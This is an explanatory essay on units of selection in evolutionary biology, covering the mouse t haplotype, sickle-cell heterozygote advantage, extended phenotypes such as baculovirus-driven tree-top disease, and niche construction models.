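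### Why "vehicle" fits a carrier badly

Each of these explanations places selection at a different level, among sperm, embryos, adult mice or groups. Dawkins called the thing selection acts on directly a "vehicle" and compared it to "a machine programmed to preserve and propagate" the replicators inside it. A carrier male has both + and *t*. His body serves both when he finds food or escapes a cat, but when he makes sperm, *t* disables the sperm that contain +.

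Dawkins compared the genes in an animal to a rowing crew, who can win only if they pull together. That describes most genes most of the time, since they all leave the body by the same route and with the same chances. The *t* haplotype doesn't fit the comparison, but it does fit his theory of genes, in which alleles at the same locus compete and the other genes in the body are just part of a gene's environment.

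Hull wanted a term that assumed less about bodies. His 1980 definitions required a replicator to pass on its structure directly and an interactor to interact directly with its environment. Godfrey-Smith points out that the 1988 versions omit "directly". In the later versions, a replicator passes on its structure "largely intact in successive replications", while an interactor "interacts as a cohesive whole with its environment" and "this interaction causes replication to be differential". Hull used "evolver" for what changes as a result, usually a lineage such as a species.

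The changes make the definitions easier to apply to *t*. Mutations alter some of its 30 million or more letters, so "largely intact" is a more realistic standard than perfect copying. The word "causes" also rules out things that only accompany success. If carriers in some population had unusually long whiskers, whisker length would be associated with the spread of *t* without causing it.

In 1980 Hull described selection as a process in which the fortunes of interactors affect "the replicators that produced them". That phrase still fits this case awkwardly, because the father's whole genome, including *t*, helped to produce his + sperm. What matters here is which chromosome each sperm carries rather than which genes built it.

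The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the term changed because interactors are active causes, while vehicles are passive. Sterelny, in *Return of the group*, thinks it is a mistake to treat the two as equivalent, because Hull was describing a general role in evolution and Dawkins was trying to capture what is distinctive about organisms. That seems right, although Dawkins allowed groups as candidate vehicles. The picture of a vehicle as a machine with passengers suits a mouse much better than a sperm or a family of mice.

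### Sperm, embryos, chromosomes and groups

In a carrier male, the interactors are the sperm. They differ in how well their tails work, and this affects which chromosome reaches the egg. Embryos are interactors later, because only *t*/*t* embryos die. If carriers survive less well than +/+ mice, adult mice are interactors as well. These forms of selection act on the same replicator in the same population, but selection among sperm favors *t*, while selection among embryos and any selection among adults act against it.

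Some philosophers would put the interactor lower still, citing meiotic drive as a case in which only the genes' own traits matter. For *t* this seems an overstatement, because the advantage depends on how sperm swim. A better example comes from wild mice in which two chromosomes have fused into one. A female may inherit the fused chromosome from one parent and the two separate ones from the other. When she makes an egg, half of the chromosomes go into a polar body, a tiny cell that does not become the egg. In some of these females, the fused chromosome ends up in the polar body more often than chance would predict. Here the chromosome's own structure affects whether it is passed on, so the chromosome is both replicator and interactor.

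Breeding groups are harder to classify. "Cohesive whole" is vague when mice move between groups, and Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, who defend group selection, complained that Hull had not defined the interactor precisely enough for difficult cases. Godfrey-Smith agrees that the concept is hard to apply to such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, biologists have statistical methods for identifying interactors. One is contextual analysis, which estimates how much an individual's success depends on a trait of its group after allowing for the individual's own traits.

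With the male-sterile versions of *t*, a +/+ female breeds normally in most groups but leaves no young if the only males in her group are *t*/*t*. The make-up of the group, rather than her genotype, explains her failure, so by this test the group is an interactor. The lethal versions give a weaker case. A carrier female loses nearly half her embryos if her mate is also a carrier and none if he is not, but each dead embryo's own genotype accounts for its death.

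The chance loss of *t* from a group is not selection, because it does not depend on how well the group does. Selection between groups begins if groups without *t* then send out more migrants. They might well, since at *m* = 0.95 a group in which every adult is a carrier loses 47.5 per cent of its embryos.

Selection between groups also depends on how migrants travel. According to the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, early models of group selection commonly assumed that migrants from all groups mix in one pool before forming new ones. Mixing makes new groups more alike, which weakens selection between them. If several mice from the same group leave together and found the next one, a group without *t* tends to give rise to other groups without it, and group selection can work over a much wider range of conditions. Laboratory and breeding experiments have produced large changes by selecting whole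 groups, but experimenters can make that selection much stronger than it is in the wild.

### Burying the vehicle

In a 1994 journal article, Wilson and Sober argued that biologists had rejected group selection for an irrelevant reason, namely that groups are not replicators. Sexual organisms are not replicators either, yet nobody concludes that selection does not act on them. They said the relevant question is whether groups can be vehicles. If they can, a group may be organised for its own survival, as an animal is.

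The journal published replies alongside the article. In his reply, *Burying the vehicle* (1994), Dawkins wrote that he had "coined the term 'vehicle' not to praise it but to bury it". He argued that what matters in evolution is how a gene affects its own chances of being copied, and that these effects need not be grouped together in bodies. A spider's web, for example, can help a gene to spread even though the web is not part of the spider. He did not deny that organisms exist or that selection affects them.

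Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, which defends group selection, gives a less flattering explanation. It claims that Dawkins first argued that groups fail as vehicles because their members do not share a fate as the genes in one body do, and that he decided to get rid of vehicles altogether when that argument failed. It adds, reasonably, that group selection never required a completely shared fate. The *t* haplotype supports this, because the genes in a carrier male do not fully share a fate either, and he is still an interactor.

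The dates do not fit this explanation very well. Lloyd quotes Dawkins as saying in 1982, twelve years before the exchange with Wilson and Sober, that the "main purpose" of *The Extended Phenotype* was to show the weaknesses of the vehicle concept. The exchange prompted the joke about burial, but Dawkins already held the opinion behind it.

Lloyd objects that Dawkins's arguments work only against some of his opponents. They count against people who think the individual organism is the only possible vehicle, or who assume that whatever selection acts on must also have the resulting adaptations. They don't count against people who are asking what interacts with the environment. Dawkins had said much the same. He called the debate about groups and organisms "a factual dispute about the level at which selection is most effective in nature", and said that his own argument was about what "unit of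 selection" ought to mean.

### Lloyd's four questions

Lloyd separates four questions that people have asked under the heading of units of selection:

- What is copied? (the replicator)
- What interacts with the environment? (the interactor)
- What benefits from the process in the long run? (the beneficiary)
- What has the adaptations that selection produces? (the manifestor of adaptation)

For *t*, the replicator is easy to identify because the inversions hold the whole region together. The interactors are sperm, embryos, probably adult mice, and possibly groups. Dawkins would say that *t* itself benefits, which explains why no one should expect the bias to help mice. But Godfrey-Smith called this kind of benefit a metaphor, and it adds nothing to the fact that *t* disables + sperm and is therefore passed on more often.

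Whether the poison and antidote of *t* are an adaptation depends on what the word means. In a weak sense, an adaptation is any trait that is common because of selection. Williams's stricter sense also requires good design that selection built up over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with peppered moths and Darwin's finches. Dark moths existed before they became common, so their colour is an adaptation only in the weak sense. The finches' beaks changed beyond the original range of variation into new tools for eating particular seeds. The poison and antidote look like the finch case, because they have several parts that work only in combination. The inversions may be part of the design, or they may be what allowed it to last.

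If the extinction of groups helps to keep *t* rare, groups are interactors, but they need not have any adaptation against *t*, meaning a trait that exists because it protected earlier groups. Sewall Wright, an American geneticist, had distinguished selection between groups from selection "for group advantage", and Lloyd thinks Maynard Smith, Williams and Dawkins were slow to see the difference. Maynard Smith accepted part of the blame in 1987, writing that for him the phrase "group selection" had come to imply groups isolated enough to evolve as units, and not merely selection acting on groups. When Lloyd set out the four questions, Maynard Smith agreed with her diagnosis but doubted that the confusion would end easily.

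Lloyd's list has changed somewhat since then. In *Units of Selection*, Suárez and Lloyd distinguish at least three concepts: the interactor, the manifestor of adaptation, and a broader version of the replicator that includes things that reproduce without exact copying. The beneficiary is not one of the three, but for the mouse, at least, leaving it out makes very little difference.

### What the choice of word changes

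Biologists who prefer "vehicle", "interactor" or neither word will all calculate *q* = 0.385 from a transmission rate of 0.95, because neither term appears in the formula. The choice of word also doesn't settle whether a formula that tracks only *t* describes the causes of *t*'s spread or is just a record of its frequency. The sickle-cell allele illustrates that dispute better.

The choice of term affects what researchers measure. Someone who thinks of the mouse as the vehicle will naturally measure how long carriers live and how many young they raise. These numbers cannot explain why *t* spreads, because its advantage arises among the sperm of a single male. Looking for interactors at every level leads researchers to measure sperm, count dead embryos and record which groups survive, and each of these supplies a different part of the explanation. It also leaves open whether something unlike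 an animal, such as a firm, could be an interactor.

The term "vehicle" has also made a bad argument against group selection look better than it is. The argument is that a unit of selection must be a body that its genes built for their own preservation, so groups of mice can be ruled out without studying them. On Hull's definition, whether a group is an interactor depends on evidence about migration, extinction and litter size. For the lethal versions of *t*, that evidence may show that selection between groups hardly matters, but the definition alone does not settle the question.

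## Sickle-cell anaemia: whether selection of genes is a cause or a way of counting

The allele that causes sickle-cell anaemia keeps some of its carriers alive, which seems a more ordinary way to succeed than the *t* haplotype's disabling of rival sperm. Yet critics made this allele their standard counterexample to the gene's-eye view, the idea that natural selection is fundamentally a contest among alleles.

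The sickle allele, S, differs by a single DNA letter from the usual allele, A, in a gene for one of the hemoglobin chains. In people with two copies of S, the hemoglobin clumps when oxygen runs short and bends the red blood cells into sickle shapes, which block small blood vessels. Without treatment, many of these people die in childhood. But one copy gives substantial protection against malaria, according to *Brian Charlesworth on why a new finding supposedly showing that neo Darwinism* (2022), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, Why Evolution Is True. So where malaria is common, people with one copy of each allele (AS) do better than either AA or SS people. Biologists call this heterozygote advantage, since a heterozygote has two different alleles at a locus. Another post on the blog calls sickle-cell anaemia the classic example and one of the few known.

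### The standard model

Fitness is measured relative to AS people, who have a fitness of 1. AA people have fitness 1 − *s*, where *s* is the fitness they lose to malaria because they lack protection. SS people have fitness 1 − *t*, where *t* is the fitness they lose to sickle-cell disease (unrelated to the mouse's *t*). The frequency of A is *p* and the frequency of S is *q*, so *p* + *q* = 1.

If people mate at random, any given allele has an A as its partner with probability *p* and an S with probability *q*. The average fitness of each allele is then:

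- for A: *p*(1 − *s*) + *q* = 1 − *sp*
- for S: *p* + *q*(1 − *t*) = 1 − *tq*

The frequencies stop changing when the two averages are equal, that is, when *sp* = *tq*. Since *p* is 1 − *q*, this gives

*q* = *s*/(*s* + *t*)

If malaria reduces the fitness of AA people by 15 per cent and sickle-cell disease is always fatal before adulthood, then *s* = 0.15 and *t* = 1, and S settles at a frequency of 0.15/1.15, or about 0.13. The table shows what happens at other frequencies.

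| Frequency of S | Average fitness of S | Average fitness of A | Frequency of S in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.055 |
| 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.35 |

When S is rare, nearly every copy is paired with an A and protects its carrier from malaria. As S becomes more common, more copies are paired with another S and are lost when their carriers die of sickle-cell anaemia.

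The formula also predicts the effects of medicine. If doctors halved the loss of fitness from the anaemia while malaria remained as severe, *t* would be 0.5 and the frequency of S would rise to about 0.23. If malaria disappeared and the anaemia was still fatal, the frequency of S would fall from 0.13 to about 0.06 in ten generations.

### Equal fitness, unequal deaths

Take 5,290 babies born when S is at its resting frequency, and read the fitnesses as chances of surviving to adulthood.

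| Genotype | Born | Die | Copies of A lost | Copies of S lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 4,000 | 600 | 1,200 | 0 |
| AS | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SS | 90 | 90 | 0 | 180 |
| Total | 5,290 | 690 | 1,200 | 180 |

The babies began with 9,200 copies of A and 1,380 copies of S, so each allele has lost 13 per cent of its copies. The alleles have exactly the same average fitness, so neither becomes more common, even though 690 children have died because of their genotypes.

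In 1982 Lewontin and the philosopher Elliott Sober built an argument on this case in *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection*. One can always represent evolution by natural selection with a number for each allele that measures how strongly selection favours or disfavours it. By their account, several biologists had therefore thought it simplest to say that all selection is for or against single genes.

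Sober and Lewontin accepted that allele fitnesses can always be calculated but denied that they always describe causes. In the sickle-cell case, the fitness of S is an average over people with one copy and people with two. It falls from 0.99 to 0.50 as S goes from rare to common, although the allele's chemistry stays the same and only its usual partner changes. At equilibrium the two alleles have equal average fitness, so someone who looked only at those averages would conclude that there was no selection. Sober and Lewontin held that selection here acts on the genotypes, and that the fitness of an allele is bookkeeping we work out afterwards.

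The complaint that allele fitnesses are "only averages" can't be quite enough to rule out alleles as causes, though, because genotype fitnesses are averages too. AA people die of malaria more often in a marshy village than in a dry one, and the AA fitness of 0.85 averages over both. The average for S is misleading because S helps when paired with A and kills when paired with another S, so the average describes neither case.

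### Naked genes

The biologist Ernst Mayr raised a related objection. He argued that genes do not exist as independent objects, so "naked genes" can never be the target of selection. He also cited the sickle-cell gene, which may help people with one copy and is often lethal to people with two. He noted that many genes have different fitness values in different genotypes, and that many affect more than one trait.

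Mayr's "never" is too strong, because Spiegelman's RNA molecules were naked and selection acted on them. But he is right about most genes in most animals. Mosquitoes and parasites, for example, encounter the S allele only in a person's blood.

Dawkins can agree with that. Lloyd (2005) points out in *Why the Gene Will Not Return* that Dawkins's "unit of selection" is the replicator, not the vehicle. A child who dies of malaria is a vehicle that failed, and selection among vehicles changes which replicators survive.

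The sickle-cell case even supports this half of his theory. AS is the best genotype in the model, but it can't take over because sexual reproduction doesn't copy it. When two AS people have children, on average a quarter are AA, half AS and a quarter SS. If people reproduced as stick insects do, an AS mother would have only AS daughters. The AS line would outgrow the AA line by about 18 per cent a generation, and eventually nobody would die of either disease. So genotype affects whether a person survives, but only the alleles last over the generations, as in Williams's example of Socrates.

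Dawkins's claim that the gene's-eye view is simpler is harder to defend. In his 1981 reply to Midgley, he offered the selfish gene as a simple alternative to explanations in terms of the individual, which he thought correct if carefully put but easy to misunderstand. His example was maternal care. We can say that caring for young raises a mother's inclusive fitness, which is roughly her success in getting copies of her genes into later generations through her own young or other relatives. We can also say that genes for caring tend to survive in the bodies of infants that were cared for, while genes for neglect tend to end up in dead infants. He called these explanations "essentially the same thing".

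Maternal care is easier to describe with a gene-level sentence, but no sentence of that form works for S. "Genes for sickling tend to survive in the bodies of protected children" is true of the copies in 1,200 of the babies above and false of the copies in the other 90. To be correct, the sentence has to mention the allele each copy is paired with, which makes it about as complicated as a statement about genotypes.

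### The other allele as environment

In 1988 the philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher accepted that complication but argued that it is compatible with selection of genes. A gene's effects always depend on its environment. A gene for thick fur helps in the cold and may be a burden in the heat, but it can still be selected. Sterelny and Kitcher treated the other allele at the locus as one more part of the gene's environment.

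They divided the copies of both alleles into two sets, which Lloyd sets out as follows. One set contains every copy that has an S for its partner, and the other contains every copy that has an A. Among the 5,290 babies, the sets look like this:

| Partner | Copies of A at birth | Copies of A that survive | Copies of S at birth | Copies of S that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1,200 | 1,200 | 180 | 0 |
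| A | 8,000 | 6,800 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Among alleles paired with an S, A does better, and all the S copies disappear. Among alleles paired with an A, S does better, rising from 13 per cent of the copies before selection to 15 per cent of the survivors. Selection is strong in both sets, but the two changes cancel out. This answers the equilibrium argument, because a gene-level description that keeps track of partners still shows selection, which is lost only when each allele is given a single average.

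Sterelny and Kitcher concluded from this that every selection process has an account in which genes are the causes, and that this account is as good as any other. They also said that biologists who insist on describing selection at one level posit "targets of selection" that do not exist. Two years later, with the philosopher Kenneth Waters, they urged philosophers and biologists to stop quibbling about the real unit of selection and turn to more serious projects.

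### Translating between genes and genotypes

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, worked out how far one description can replace the other in any population where individuals of two types gather into groups, reproduce and disperse. They mainly had social groups in mind, but the same mathematics covers alleles. A "gene group" of two forms when a sperm fertilises an egg, and it breaks up when the grown animal makes its own eggs or sperm.

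One description gives a fitness to each member of the group, depending on the company it is in. Let *α* be the fitness of an A in a group of *n* members of which *i* are A, and *β* the fitness of an S in the same group. The other description gives a total output, *π*, to the group as a whole, and adds *φ*, the share of that output made up of copies of A. Anyone with the first pair of numbers can calculate the second:

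*π* = *iα* + (*n* − *i*)*β*

*φ* = *iα*/*π*

The calculation also runs backwards:

*α* = *φπ*/*i*

*β* = (1 − *φ*)*π*/(*n* − *i*)

For the sickle-cell alleles, *n* is 2 and the numbers are easy to check.

| Pair | Fitness of each A (*α*) | Fitness of each S (*β*) | Output of the pair (*π*) | Share that is A (*φ*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.85 | none present | 1.70 | 1 |
| AS | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
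| SS | none present | 0 | 0 | no output to share |

In the AS row, multiplying the pair's output of 2 by A's share of one-half gives the single A's value of 1. The two descriptions contain the same facts and predict the same frequencies in the next generation.

Sickle-cell anaemia differs from the mouse gene in the share column. An AS parent passes on A and S equally often, so neither allele gains on the other within one person, and all the selection is between pairs of alleles. A male mouse who passes *t* to 95 per cent of his young also has an output of 2 in these units, if he breeds normally, but *t* accounts for 1.9 of it and the ordinary chromosome for 0.1. Either description can express this contrast, one as an unequal share and the other as unequal fitnesses of the two partners.

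Kerr and Godfrey-Smith think each description makes some facts easier to see, and they recommend switching between them even when studying a single case. The gene-level description makes it easy to predict where a population will end up. If pairing is random, we need only know which allele does better beside an S and which does better beside an A. If A does better beside both, it takes over. In the sickle-cell case, A does better beside S and S does better beside A, so both persist.

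They find the same pattern in the hawk-dove game, a model of animals that contest a resource such as territory. A hawk always fights for it, while a dove retreats from a hawk and shares with another dove. In their version, a hawk gets 5 against a dove and 2 against another hawk, while a dove gets 3 against a hawk and 4 against another dove. With these numbers, whichever type is rarer does better, so the mixture settles at half and half. An S allele in a population of A's is in much the same position as a hawk among doves.

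The group-level description is better for other purposes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known model of cooperation, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. The pair totals are 2 for two defectors, 5 for a mixed pair and 6 for two cooperators. These totals clearly show that cooperators are good for their group, whereas the individual payoffs clearly show that defectors will win if pairs form at random.

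Neither set of fitnesses specifies how often each kind of pair occurs. The equilibrium formula assumes random mating, which lets us work out the genotype frequencies from the allele frequencies. Suppose instead that one baby in ten received two copies of the same ancestral allele because its parents were related, which would be a very high rate. SS births would rise from 1.7 to 2.8 per cent, and S would fall from its equilibrium frequency of 0.130 to 0.119 in one generation. A model that recorded only allele frequencies could not predict this change, because two populations with the same allele frequencies can change differently.

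### What the critics say is missing

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith expressly leave open whether selection on groups is a causal force, which is what Sober wanted to know. He and David Sloan Wilson had argued that a model that assigns fitnesses only to individuals can get the numbers right and still misdescribe the causes of altruism. Sober and Wilson have since said that they do not think every individual-level statement misdescribes the causes.

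Lloyd objects more specifically that to calculate the average fitness of A, Sterelny and Kitcher need to know how an A does beside another A and beside an S, and these are the fitnesses of the AA and AS genotypes under new names. Godfrey-Smith and Lewontin showed in 1993 that one can build the same model from allele frequencies or genotype frequencies, but the allele version still used a genotype fitness. Waters admits that the number for "S beside A" may equal the number for AS people, but he says the two mean different things, since the first describes the prospects of a gene and the second those of a pair. Lloyd answers that if we can get the first number only by finding the second, the gene-level model depends on the genotype model and is no rival to it.

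Lloyd asks the same question about how to decide which environments to include. Sterelny and Kitcher split the alleles by partner because they already knew partners matter in sickle-cell anaemia. For the mouse gene, Waters would split them further, by the carrier's sex and breeding group. Biologists learn that sex and breeding group matter by looking for interactors, in Hull's sense, at each level. Sterelny and Kitcher even suggest using one of the statistical tests Robert Brandon had proposed for finding interactors. So, in Lloyd's view, they still have to work out where the interactors are, a question they had told everyone else to drop.

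Most of this seems right. To measure the fitness of an S beside an A, researchers have to count AS people and see how many survive and have children. Studying the allele by itself would not give the figure. But Lloyd's argument is weaker when she says that the gene-level causes are merely derived from the higher-level ones, because how we discover a cause doesn't determine what the cause is. If a child with one S survives an infection that would have killed her AA sister, the allele made the difference by altering the hemoglobin in her blood cells, even though we learned this by studying children.

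Her objection counts heavily against the claim that there are no targets of selection. She argues that relabelling a model without adding evidence gives us no reason to change our minds about the causes it describes. If "S beside A" and "an AS person" pick out the same events, we can't use the gene-level version to show that the person played no part in them. For the same reason, the gene-level version need not be false wherever the genotype version is true.

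The translation also applies only to some cases. The groups that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith model break up every generation, as pairs of alleles do. Lloyd notes that the arguments about translation do not apply to Lewontin and Dunn's model of the house mouse, in which whole breeding groups die out.

### When an allele's effect changes sign

The gene's-eye view still works fairly well as a theory of what lasts and as a method of calculation. It can also be a theory of causes if we specify the allele's partner and environment. But the sickle-cell case refutes the argument from simplicity that Sober and Lewontin attacked, because giving each allele a single fitness is not simpler if that number has to be recalculated every generation from the genotype fitnesses.

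S is an extreme case, though. In a sooty wood, birds find pale peppered moths more easily than dark ones. Paired with a pale allele, a dark allele does better than a pale one would, because it makes the moth dark. Paired with another dark allele, it does no better than a pale one would, because the moth is dark either way. The size of the advantage depends on the partner, as Mayr said of many genes, but the dark allele never does worse than the pale one. It is therefore fair to describe the cause by saying that selection favours the dark allele, even though its average fitness changes as it spreads. Few known cases of heterozygote advantage are as clear as sickle-cell anaemia, so this simple description will usually do for a single locus, but anyone who uses it still has to check that the allele's effect doesn't reverse when its partner changes.

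## Beaver dams and manipulated hosts: the extended phenotype and niche construction

The sickle-cell allele affects its own success through the blood of the people who carry it. An allele that made beavers build higher dams would affect its success through sticks, mud and river water. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins argued that natural selection works the same way in both cases, and that a dam is as much part of a beaver gene's phenotype as a tail is. Niche construction theory instead counts the dam as part of the environment, which beavers change in ways that alter selection on themselves and their neighbours.

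### From caddis cases to cuckoos

Dawkins started with things that animals build. Caddis larvae, the young of a group of moth-like insects, live in streams inside tubes they make from sand, stones or bits of leaf. The tube protects the larva's soft body much as a shell protects a snail. Biologists speak of a gene for shell colour, meaning that snails with different alleles grow shells of different colours. If larvae with one allele picked dark stones and larvae with another picked pale ones, there would be a gene for stone colour in the same sense.

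A gene can affect a stone as it affects a shell, indirectly, through a chain of causes. The chain runs from the DNA through proteins and cells to the finished shell, and in the caddis larva it continues through nerves and behaviour to the stones. Write It or Bust's *Extended phenotype* (2008), a reader's notes on the book, explains that a geneticist compares alleles by their end results and need not know the route from allele to result, even if it passes through several bodies. The same reasoning applies to spiders' webs, beaver dams and the lakes behind the dams.

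Dawkins next extended the argument from stones to other animals. Flukes are parasitic flatworms, some of which spend part of their lives inside snails. Snails that carry certain flukes have thicker shells than healthy snails. A thick shell protects a snail but uses material and energy that could go into eggs, so selection on the snail's own genes should favour a compromise. The fluke's genes are not passed on in the snail's eggs, so they would do better if the snail spent more on staying alive and less on breeding. Dawkins therefore suggested that the thicker shell might be an effect of fluke genes, though he could not rule out that it was a side effect of infection or the snail's own defence. If he was right, both snail and fluke genes affect the shell's thickness.

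In the last step of his argument, which he called action at a distance, Dawkins dropped the condition that the manipulator live inside its host, as a fluke lives inside a snail. A young cuckoo in a reed warbler's nest gets food because its calls and brightly coloured open mouth stimulate the warbler to feed it. An allele that makes the calls more effective spreads because of its effect on the warbler, which does not carry it. Dawkins concluded that an animal's behaviour tends to favour the survival of the genes for that behaviour, whether or not the animal carries them. The body then has no special place in the theory, which is why he wanted to discard the concept of the vehicle.

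### What does not count

Almost everything an animal does leaves some trace, so Dawkins needed to limit which effects count as part of the phenotype. Knowledge (XXG)'s *The Extended Phenotype*, an encyclopedia article, quotes part of his condition: such effects must be candidates for adaptations that exist for "the benefit of alleles responsible for variations in them". This means that animals with different alleles must produce different effects, and the difference must change how many copies of those alleles there are later.

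An effect of an allele counts as part of its extended phenotype only if the effect influences whether the allele spreads. A wading bird's footprints do not meet this condition, because although an allele that altered the shape of the foot would alter the footprints, the footprints do not affect the bird's survival. According to the article, Dawkins held that buildings do not qualify either, because a building's design does not make its architect's alleles more or less likely to spread. A beaver's lake seems to meet the condition. Deep water covers the entrance to the lodge and lets beavers swim to food with less danger from predators, so if an allele for higher dams makes the lake deeper, it can spread because of the lake.

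The weak point of the argument in 1982 was the evidence that different alleles produce different effects. Nobody had studied the genetics of caddis cases, but Dawkins inferred that genetic differences must have existed at some time, since otherwise selection could not have shaped the cases. The inference is reasonable for a structure that complicated, but less secure for something like a thickened shell, which might have several causes. The best test would be to change a single gene in one organism and look for the effect in another.

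### One virus gene and a climbing caterpillar

Healthy caterpillars of the European gypsy moth, *Lymantria dispar*, spend the day in bark cracks or soil, where birds are less likely to find them, and climb up to feed at night. Caterpillars infected with a certain baculovirus, a type of insect virus, climb to the top of the tree just before they die. Each body then liquefies and releases millions of virus particles, which rain helps to spread. Foresters have known about this "tree top disease" for more than a century.

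Hoover, Grove and colleagues (2011), in *A Gene for an Extended Phenotype*, suspected that a virus gene called *egt* makes infected caterpillars climb. The gene's enzyme inactivates the caterpillar's moulting hormone by attaching a sugar to it. The researchers infected newly moulted caterpillars with one of six versions of the virus and injected others with fluid containing no virus. Each caterpillar then lived in a tall plastic bottle with food at the bottom and a fibreglass screen to climb.

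| Versions of the virus | State of *egt* | Where the caterpillars died |
|---|---|---|
| Two natural strains | Intact | High in the bottle |
| Two engineered strains | Broken by a foreign gene inserted into it | At the bottom |
| Two repaired strains | Put back in place of the foreign gene | High in the bottle |

The repaired strains help rule out unintended damage from engineering the virus. If such damage had kept the caterpillars low, restoring *egt* would not have brought the climbing back. The use of two different foreign genes also makes it unlikely that either was responsible.

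The caterpillars behaved much alike through the early and middle stages of infection, whether or not the virus had a working *egt*. Late in the infection, those whose virus lacked it went back down and died at the bottom, while the others stayed up. Hoover and colleagues proposed that the loss of moulting hormone keeps the caterpillars up. Alternatively, they suggested, low levels of the hormone might make an infected caterpillar less ill, so that it goes on looking for leaves for longer.

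Later work supports this more cautious reading. *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour* studied a related virus in the caterpillar *Spodoptera exigua* and found that *egt* lengthens the time to death. Caterpillars infected with the mutant virus died before reaching the stage at which the others climbed. *High-resolution analysis of baculovirus-induced host manipulation in the domestic silkworm, Bombyx mori* lists two other baculoviruses in which deleting *egt* does not alter the host's behaviour. Ros, van Houte and colleagues (2015) asked in *Baculovirus-induced tree-top disease* how general the gene's role is, and so far it seems to vary from one virus to another.

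Another virus gene, *ptp*, makes some infected caterpillars wander further along the ground. *The Baculovirus Uses a Captured Host Phosphatase to Induce Enhanced Locomotory Activity* reports that baculoviruses appear to have acquired both genes from an ancestral host. The protein that *ptp* encodes can act as an enzyme, but the silkworm virus does not seem to need that activity to change the caterpillar's behaviour. It does need the protein as a structural part of the virus particle. Without the protein, the virus's genes are much less active in several tissues, especially the brain. A gene can therefore affect a host's behaviour just by aiding the infection.

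None of this counts against the first half of Dawkins's condition, which concerns the difference between alleles. Gypsy moth caterpillars die at different heights depending on whether the virus carries *egt*, however the gene causes this. The second half is less secure, because Hoover and colleagues measured where caterpillars died, not how many new caterpillars each body infected. Ros and colleagues say only that a high death "is thought to" help the virus reach the leaves below. Alternatively, *egt* may have spread because it stops caterpillars from moulting. According to *Viral- and fungal-mediated behavioral manipulation of hosts*, a review of the field, a caterpillar that does not moult feeds for longer, which lets the virus multiply more. The climbing might then be a by-product that happens to look useful. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to compare how far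 the virus spreads from bodies at different heights that contain the same amount of virus.

The case also shows why Hull's term "interactor" is more useful here than Dawkins's "vehicle". An infected caterpillar is a cohesive whole, and where it dies affects how many virus copies reach new hosts, so it is an interactor for the virus. It is an odd vehicle, though, because caterpillar genes build nearly all of its structure. The virus copies inside it may also contribute unequally, since a mutant without *egt* would benefit from the enzyme made by normal virus in the same caterpillar. Selection for *egt* is therefore strongest when each caterpillar contains mostly one kind of virus.

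### Inheriting a changed environment

Dawkins explained the dam by the genes that affect it. Lewontin's essays of the early 1980s asked a different question, about the assumption that the environment sets a problem and organisms adapt to solve it. George Williams still held that view in 1992, when he wrote that "organisms adapt to their environment, never vice versa." In its simplest form, with *O* for the organism and *E* for the environment, it says:

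d*O*/d*t* = *f*(*O*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*E*)

Lewontin argued that organisms and their environments each change in ways that depend on both. He wrote this as d*O*/d*t* = *f*(*O*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*O*, *E*). The second equation replaced d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*E*), which assumes that the environment changes on its own.

John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman developed this into a research programme. Their book *Niche Construction* (2003) begins with two roles that organisms play in evolution. Organisms carry genes, surviving and reproducing under selection from their environments, and they also change some of those environments. This division differs from the one between replicators and interactors, since both roles belong to the organism.

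Laland and Sterelny (2006), in *Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction*, define niche construction as the process by which organisms modify their own or each other's niches through their metabolism, activities and choices. Moving to a damper place counts, because it changes the conditions an animal experiences even though the place itself stays the same. Some earlier biologists, including Theodosius Dobzhansky, thought that only humans did much niche construction. Laland and Sterelny answer with a census that includes about 9,500 known species of ants and 2,000 of termites, nearly all of which build some kind of nest, and 140,000 species of butterflies and moths, most of which make a cocoon.

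Many of these changes outlast the animals that made them. Families of beavers often maintain a dam for decades, which can be much longer than any one beaver lives. A young beaver born there inherits its parents' genes and their pond. Odling-Smee called this second kind of legacy an ecological inheritance. It can also pass to unrelated animals, since a frog or an unrelated beaver that moves in inherits the same pond.

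That makes it a peculiar kind of inheritance. Offspring inherit separate copies of a gene but share a single pond. If the parents left a gap in the dam, the young that stay will live with it, but the gap won't reappear in the dams their siblings build elsewhere. The dam is therefore no more a replicator than the five-legged stick insect is. Burrows may be a better candidate for copying, as biologists have argued for populations that have no exact copies. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman admit that they gave too little thought to mechanisms of inheritance. Their main claim was that changed environments can last long enough to affect later evolution, whatever we call the legacy.

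### A resource that outlasts its makers

In *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction* (1996), Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman used a model with two loci to find out how niche construction affects evolution. Alleles at the first locus affect the amount of a resource, *R*, in the environment, and *R* affects selection on alleles at the second. For example, *R* could be the amount of good soil that generations of earthworms have made, and the second locus might affect how much mucus a worm produces.

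*Niche Construction on Environmental Gradients* gives a later version, in which the resource changes each generation through natural loss, natural renewal and the organisms' activity. With *p* as the frequency of the constructing allele, one can write the rule as:

*R*′ = *kR*(1 − *gp*) + *bp* + *c*

Here *k* is the fraction of the resource that lasts from one generation to the next, *b* is how much organisms add, *g* is how much they destroy, and *c* is natural renewal. If organisms do nothing, the resource settles at *c*/(1 − *k*). The constants keep *R* between 0 and 1.

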